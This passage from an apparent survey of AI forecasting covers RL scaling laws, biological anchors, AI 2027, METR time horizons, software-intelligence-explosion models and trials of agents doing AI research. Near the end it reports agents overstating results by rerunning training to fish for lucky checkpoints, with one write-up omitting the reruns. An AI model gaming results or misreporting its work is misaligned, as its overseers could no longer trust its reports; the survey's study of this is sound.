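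That forecast covered only a doubling of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range, with agents that learned two video games using between 10^14 and 10^19 operations. The agents' average game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the team used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. In the game Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points, so an agent with ten times the compute of another should win about 80% of the time. A line fitted between 10^15 and 10^17 operations predicted ratings at 10^19 that were about 80 points too high in both games.

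As in the dispute over sudden abilities, changing the measure made progress look regular. But an Elo rating ranks agents against one another without measuring what any of them can do. In the second game, Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 operations, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. The team thinks this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. An agent that swaps one skill for another does not need a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Because such effects depend on each game's rules, Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law covers all of reinforcement learning.

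### From pretraining loss to ability after reinforcement learning

Chess lets researchers study both stages of training together with little compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before moving. They then tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, using 10^16 to 10^20 operations for the reinforcement learning.

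Pretraining loss predicted the later results well. At the highest compute, it ranked the models in almost the same order as their puzzle scores did, with a correlation of 0.99. Within each run, every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by about the same amount, and by more for models that had seen more games. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

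This is the best evidence so far that loss can forecast an ability after both stages of training, but the case was favourable because the pretraining text and the test concerned the same game and the recipe stayed fixed. The team could also fit the curve that turns loss into a score only after finishing the reinforcement learning runs, which a developer trying to forecast a new ability would not have.

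Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of these curves. They assume that a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and that the later part of training changes only how often it picks a strategy that works. Call that probability p. A softmax function turns the model's preference for such strategies into p, so a small rise in the preference raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). Training pushes the preference up in proportion to the same slope. In the simplest case, the two effects multiply:

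rate of change of p ∝ p²(1 − p)²

Progress is fastest when the model succeeds half the time, and slow when it almost never or almost always succeeds. At a 1% success rate, progress is about 640 times slower than at 50%. This is one reason reinforcement learning depends on good pretraining, since a model that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from.

The team proved that both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute approximate this behaviour over a limited range. In their runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the two curves were almost identical over the first 200 training steps. They separated when the team trained to 350 steps, nearly double the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The theory explains why both formulas fit, but it does not predict where a real model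 will level off. It also assumes a single training problem, fixed features, and working and non-working strategies that start equally likely within each group.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

A model can also do better after training if it gets more compute for each problem. The simplest way to use it is to make several independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. This only helps if there is a way to recognise the correct attempt, such as a proof checker or a program's tests.

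A model's average score on single attempts doesn't determine how many problems it can solve when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its average on single attempts rises from 1% to 54%. But with a thousand attempts per problem, the base model would solve nearly all 100, while the trained model would solve only 60.

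Cheng and colleagues saw milder versions of this, most often in mathematics, where training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. In chess, Shen and colleagues found a possible reason for such mixed results. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning turned some very rare correct moves into common ones, but it also made the model more likely to choose some wrong moves.

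Longer reasoning is harder to describe with a formula because each step depends on the ones before it. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's answers from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, training progressed more slowly at first but reached a higher pass rate. Because the limit on reasoning affected how high the pass rate could rise with training, the effects of training compute and reasoning compute cannot be forecast separately.

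Trends across released models don't separate the effects of longer reasoning from those of heavier reinforcement learning, because developers introduced both within the same few months. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), examined four measures of ability, including the length of task that models can complete. On three of them, models that reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at machine-learning problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A forecast of research ability would have to cover tasks that are harder to check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

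## Forecasts of how hard self-improving general AI would be

Since at least 2020, forecasters have published estimates of what it would take to build a self-improving general AI. One estimate measures the difficulty by the compute needed for training, another by the years of human research still to do, and a third by the length of task that a model must be able to complete. In each case, the forecaster can measure more or less well how fast the field is moving, but has to guess how far it still has to go.

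### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that matches human abilities, and how much compute developers could afford in each future year. Her forecast date was the year in which developers could first afford enough.

Cotra based the compute requirement on biology. An AI as capable as a person might need about as much computing power as a human brain. The compute needed to train it also depends on how long it has to act before it finds out whether it did well. If each training example covers an hour of activity instead of a second, the same number of examples takes 3,600 times as much compute. Nobody knew the right length, so Cotra made separate estimates for lengths from seconds to years. For another estimate, Cotra added up the computation in the brains of all animals over the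 course of evolution. Cotra then combined these estimates, called anchors, weighting each by how plausible it seemed.

The number of operations companies can afford depends on how much they spend and the price per operation. Better algorithms reduce the number required. Forecasters combine these factors into effective compute, which counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency the same as a doubling of operations.

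Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020. For a simplified forecast, suppose that training a human-level AI with that year's methods would take 10^35, or about a trillion times as many. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would increase by that factor in about 22 years. Cotra's more detailed model gave a median date in the 2050s.

### Why the date now looks decades late

Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. A year later, Tom Davidson added AI's effect on research to the model, which brought the median from 2053 to 2043. To find out what went wrong, Alexander used John Crox's comparison of both forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and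 hardware prices quite well, but they had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a factor of three.

Cotra chose 30% a year by judgement, starting from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, whose results imply an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate partly because researchers cannot directly optimize the training of an AI that nobody has built yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about three-tenths of the gap between Cotra's rate and Epoch AI's. The rest is the difference between the rates for image classifiers in the 2010s and for the most capable models since. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the improvements.

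The retrospective uses the figure 3.6 for two different growth rates. The first is Epoch AI's estimate that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying that by the threefold yearly gain from algorithms gives roughly the 10.7-fold total that Crox used. The second is the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. If both figures are right, the two forecasters expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, and their assumption about algorithms caused roughly three quarters of the total error. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute grows by the twelve powers of ten in the example in 12 years instead of 22. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

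The "actual" rate of 200% is uncertain, since Ho's estimate ranges from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If Gundlach's team is right that the largest gains grow with compute, forecasters cannot treat algorithmic progress as a rate independent of compute.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least-studied part of the model. Even so, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had pointed out that this was probably because the model used single fixed values for rates such as that of algorithmic progress. A range of values would have produced a much wider range of dates.

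### Whether the anchors say anything about the requirement

Crox changed the growth rates but not the compute requirement. Therefore, although the new date of 2030 looks reasonable to current forecasters, it does not show that the requirement is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had objected to the requirement from the start. He argued that brains and computers may use computation in completely different ways, so someone who does not know how a human-level AI would work learns nothing about how much computation it needs by estimating how much a brain uses. He added that averaging several such estimates does not help. He also expected a paradigm change to make the calculation irrelevant, an argument discussed in a later section.

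Alexander partly defends the method because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and a forecast that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model trained on tasks of hours to days, gives almost the same date. The requirement also affects the date less than it seems to, because growth compounds. In the example above, raising the requirement a hundredfold delays the date by about two years at the faster growth rate. Alexander leaves open whether the anchors worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

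Critics of this defence reply that averaging and multiplying guesses only works if each guess has some connection to the truth. If a forecaster multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But if one guess is unrelated to the real quantity, being careful with the other four doesn't help. They point to the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms that have little to do with how human intelligence arose. The same process produced the other anchors, and an absurdly high guess that happened to offset a low one is no evidence that the middle is correct.

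Progress since 2020 partly tests the anchors. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute has grown by about six powers of ten, half the distance in the example. Developers still need human researchers, so the lowest anchors, such as a brain-sized model trained on tasks that last seconds, were too low. But the same evidence fits a requirement of 10^31 operations as well as one of 10^38. Yudkowsky's objection still stands on the central question, because later events can show that the anchors' estimate is too small, but nothing so far has shown that it is about right.

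### How much research remains

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closer to estimating difficulty directly. The group divided the path from automated programming to superintelligence into milestones. For each step, it estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and then how much the AI systems available at that stage would speed up the work. If a step would take unaided researchers ten years and AI makes progress ten times as fast, the step takes one year, or less if the speedup grows along the way.

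Years of unaided research are a natural unit for measuring how much harder the goal is. However, the lengths of the steps are the authors' judgements. Nobody has taken any of these steps before, so there is no record of similar ones to compare them with.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 newer data had raised this to about 75%. The first result was an average over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gave more weight to compute, the subject of 7 of them, and raised that result to 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in compute and staff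 slows as they expect. The grading covers only the pace before the first milestone, so it does not test their estimates of how long the later steps would take.

The group's forecasts moved a lot during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three of the four reasons for the change concerned new measurements or a faster trend. The fourth was that Kokotajlo had shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would have to complete with 80% reliability, from about three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

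The biggest change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by that date was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

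This is a large change to base mainly on one report, much of which outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should move closer but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Both forecasts depend mostly on how fast research is going, and neither offers a new way to measure how much research is left.

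### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

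In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

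To predict a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could take over a job and then extend the trend to it. The table shows the resulting dates for several horizons, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
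| One year | 6.2 | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| Three years | 7.8 | 28 months | 4.5 years |
| 125 years | 13.2 | 4 years | 7.7 years |

The last row is meant seriously. The AI Futures Project has considered horizons from about 3 to 125 years, as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI. Because growth is exponential, this range changes the date by less than two years at the current pace. But the method is robust only if the trend continues far beyond the tasks anyone has tested and some horizon on the scale is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures team conceded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers.

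The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models, which is one reason it built the harder ones.

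### From long tasks to self-improvement

A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours or do everything a person does in that time. We can also infer little about reliability from it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle group, but a company that wanted to replace its staff would still need someone to do the tasks the model never completes.

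The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to a new hire or a freelancer. METR's own engineers, who already knew the code, were about ten times as fast as the outsiders on tasks taken from METR's code.

This may explain part of an apparent conflict with figures from inside companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. But if OpenAI's times assume staff who know the project, and such staff are ten times as fast, then METR's 27 hours correspond to 2.7 hours at OpenAI, where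 agents completed almost half the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range.

The growth rates are harder to reconcile. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% and 13% of the same two groups of tasks. A rough curve through these figures and the two from October suggests that the task length at which the agents succeed half the time rose from just under one hour to a little over two hours. That is one doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. Naam uses the length of tasks completed 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts.

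METR's tasks also differ in kind from research. According to a list Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, all of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize a single mistake. METR has begun to test tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their results on such tasks are improving.

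Forecasting self-improvement from task length therefore requires several more estimates. One is the range of skills an AI researcher needs. Wiblin points out that nobody knows whether self-improvement requires insight equal to that of the best human researchers, or whether a very large number of fast, fairly good AI researchers would be enough. Another is how much performance on other tasks improves with training on checkable ones, such as coding. Developers may know this from their own experiments, but they have not published it.

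The forecaster also needs to know how much faster research would go once AI did all of it. Companies would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. Wiblin thinks a company that replaced its whole staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, or might progress 10 or 20 times as fast. The speedup depends partly on the returns to research effort, the subject of the next section. A chart of time horizons doesn't show any of these numbers, so even if the trend continued exactly as predicted, forecasters still wouldn't know when self-improvement would begin.

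### No scale with equal units

"How much harder" makes sense only if the distance between today's models and the goal has a size. Measuring that distance requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. Lewis argues that no measure of general AI capability has one. The available measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

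Epoch AI's capability index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone method described earlier, illustrates the problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. With α equal to 1, a score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, 88% means that capability exceeds difficulty by 2 units, and 98% means that it does so by 3.9 units. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as about the same improvement as going from 88% to 98%. A straight line that stops at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark data about equally well, but with that line the first improvement is almost four times as large as the second. The ranking of the models is nearly the same either way, but the distances between them depend on which curve is used.

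Time horizons may not avoid this problem, even though an hour is a fixed length of time, because treating hours as units of capability gives strange results. Lewis uses METR's later figures of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On that scale, the 426-minute increase between the two versions would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that METR's time horizon grows exponentially largely because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder, so a steady gain in AI ability multiplies the length of the tasks within reach. In METR's data, the horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6% of tasks completed. The same results therefore show steady progress when measured by the share of tasks completed, but exponential progress when measured by the horizon.

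Even the acceleration that both measures showed in 2024 could be a result of how the measures were built. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the rate of progress changed near the point where models moved from the first set to the second. Around the same time, Epoch AI added many reasoning tests to its index, and these separate models of similar ability more sharply than the older tests did. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would look much the same. It still weakens the case for treating the two measures as independent confirmation of each other.

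Compute and research time have equal units, so a forecaster can meaningfully say that a goal will take a thousand times the compute or twice as many years. But the compute and time a goal requires change with the methods available. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon. An estimate of ten years of research is incomplete unless it specifies who does the research and with what tools. *AI 2027* does this better than most forecasts by specifying human researchers without AI, but fewer and fewer researchers work that way, so its estimates are becoming harder to check.

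### Predicting events instead

Lewis recommends that forecasters predict observable outcomes instead of relying on a scale of capability. Someone who wants to know whether AI has become a serious danger to computer security, for example, can look at recorded attacks, newly found flaws and the price of insurance. Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary of AI's overall effects, because a doubling of unemployment would matter whatever anyone thought about capability.

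Observable events can also measure progress on open-ended work, which benchmarks handle badly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put AI models in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. When Wiblin described them in July 2026, both were serving customers but losing money. The shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent, and the café's had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin would take it as strong evidence that AI can do whole jobs if these businesses made a profit against human competitors, which can be checked without a unit of capability.

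This reply to Lewis's argument succeeds for forecasts of dates and consequences. For example, grading *AI 2027* showed that its forecasts for 2025 had been too optimistic. The reply works less well for the milestones that matter most here. The definitions of an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher both refer to what a company would rather do if it had to choose, but companies that can use people and AI together never face that choice. Outsiders would have to infer the company's preference from its hiring, spending and own reports.

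A forecast date also depends on both how hard the goal is and how much effort people put into it. If developers double their spending or agree to slow down, the date changes even though the difficulty doesn't. To separate the two, a forecaster could predict whether AI agents with a fixed budget of compute and time will match an improvement that human researchers have already made. Repeating the test with larger budgets and harder improvements would show how the compute and time needed rise with difficulty, at least for problems that people have already solved.

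## Whether AI systems can improve AI: estimates and trials

If AI systems did all of AI research, each improvement would help them find the next one, but the next one would probably be harder to find. Most estimates of how far self-improvement could go come from an economic growth model in which these two effects oppose each other. In 2026, researchers began to test AI agents on real, unsolved research problems, which shows how close AI is to doing the research.

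### The growth model

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ / S^β

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of compute. E is the current research effort, and θ is a constant. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β.

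While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on S, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when software becomes twice as efficient.

If λ is 1, doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 2.69 times as much if r is 0.7 and 1.64 times as much if r is 1.4. Because the supply of research doubles each time efficiency does, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last if r is 0.7 and 0.82 times as long if r is 1.4. The table starts with a doubling in three months, the recent pace of software progress according to the research organization Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

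| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes, r = 0.7 | Total months | Months it takes, r = 1.4 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 4.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3rd | 5.4 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 5th | 9.8 | 29.6 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| 8th | 24.0 | 84.7 | 0.75 | 13.3 |
| 10th | 43.5 | 160.5 | 0.5 | 14.4 |

With r at 0.7, efficiency keeps rising but ever more slowly. With r at 1.4, any number of doublings takes less than 16.7 months in total, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within a year and a half. Real software would reach some limit first. If λ is 0.5, the pace changes more gradually, with each doubling taking 16% longer than the last when r is 0.7 and 9% less time when r is 1.4. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1.

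Automation could still have a large effect if r is below 1. If automating research made it eight times as fast at the start, every time in the table would be one eighth as long. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings would then take less than four months, compared with 15 months at the old steady pace.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI has its best data on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each change adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time needed for the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only a little more than one standard error away.

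| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 ± 0.15 |
| Image recognition, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming | Medians above 1 in all four, but none significantly |
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| AI research, as Forethought assumes | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |

Forethought's figures already include a reduction for limited compute, explained below, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

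For each of the four fields in the second row, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for efficiency and one estimate of how many authors had published on the subject, which is too little data to check whether the model fits. Some of the growth rates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on AI taking less compute to run, but the image data measure the compute used in training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many attempts a system takes to learn.

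Epoch AI's researchers have since criticized the data behind all such estimates, including their own. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which came from image recognition. Counting one company's staff and chips leaves out the academic research the company uses. If academic research has grown more slowly than company research, including it would raise r, because the same progress would have come from a smaller increase in effort.

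The output is just as hard to measure. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Ho's estimate of the yearly gain in efficiency for language models, described earlier, runs from twofold to fiftyfold. For the same growth in effort, r would be 5.6 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. An error of that size could put r above or below 1.

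### Several years of progress in one

Forethought used the growth model to simulate what would happen after a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation holds compute constant and assumes nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Each run randomly draws values for the initial speedup in software progress (between 2 and 32, with a median of 8), r, and the distance to the limit of software efficiency (6 to 16 powers of ten). As software approaches the limit, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero.

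| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Here, a year's worth of progress means the combined gains from compute and software in a recent year. Forethought attributes half of those gains to software, so achieving three years' worth of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

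The inputs are largely judgement. For example, Forethought based its estimate of the initial speedup on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. The distance to the limit is even less certain. Forethought has little confidence in the exact probabilities. Because the simulation relies on earlier estimates of r, its results are not independent evidence that r is above 1. They do show that the initial speedup and the distance to the limit also matter. Even with a favourable r, a loop would stop early if software were already close to its limit.

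### When thinking has to wait for experiments

The most serious objection to a rapid feedback loop comes from the view that machine learning is mainly empirical. If researchers can find out what works only by running experiments, then a million additional AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this the best objection to the idea and restates it with a formula from economics:

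speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. The substitution parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, they are complements, so each is of little use without the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

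| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. One study of US manufacturing found about −0.4. That value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were.

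Davidson gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research. The estimates for other industries come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, while automation might change it a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and AI researchers could save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a factory, such as stopping unpromising training runs early. Davidson considers a value between −0.2 and 0 most likely, and gives a 10 to 40% chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

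A commenter on the essay raised a more basic problem with the formula, that its ceiling depends on the starting point. If the world had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster. But today's researchers already make progress far more than a few times faster than that one person would. The formula may work for moderate changes but fail for the enormous ones that automation would bring.

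### Conflicting results from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so if the two are substitutes, companies should have bought much more compute per employee.

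Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). The two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which makes compute and thinking good substitutes.

They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models, so progress may depend on the number of experiments near that size. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

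Both results rest on 27 data points, one for each company and year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

The choice between the two versions determines how large r must be. If compute and thinking are good substitutes, the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1. If ρ is exactly 0, extra thinking has only part of its effect, so r has to be higher; when thinking and compute matter equally, for example, it must exceed 2. Forethought's r already includes this reduction, so its threshold stays at 1. If the two are complements, the loop speeds up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible,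 because human researchers alone would then already be producing explosive progress.

Davidson argues that experiments near the size of the largest training runs cannot be essential to improving algorithms. Over the past ten years, those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Researchers could therefore run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

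The scale-dependent innovations that Gundlach's team found weaken this argument. If those results hold for large models, part of the measured improvement in algorithms came from larger compute budgets and would stop if compute were held fixed. Estimates of r that attribute all of the improvement to research would then be too high. If half of the measured growth came from larger budgets, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6.

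Such innovations also make small experiments less reliable. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data did little harm on small models, but Gundlach calculated that it wasted most of the compute used to train large ones. A million AI researchers limited to small experiments could make the same mistake. But small experiments are still useful for many choices, as Lourie and colleagues showed when they compared network designs by their loss. Nobody has measured what share of future improvements will show up in small models.

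### Giving agents a research problem

The growth model starts from the point where AI can do all the research. To find out how near that point is, Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip and no internet access.

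GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied techniques it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. A company that used these agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

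Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial copy of the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 did not match it either when it had the paper's text. So the agents had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work.

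Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested less defined work. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as if for a leading conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments.

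The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human teams had started with. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the project on personalities, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, the agent tried six measures, found that none worked, and concluded that no such measure could, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

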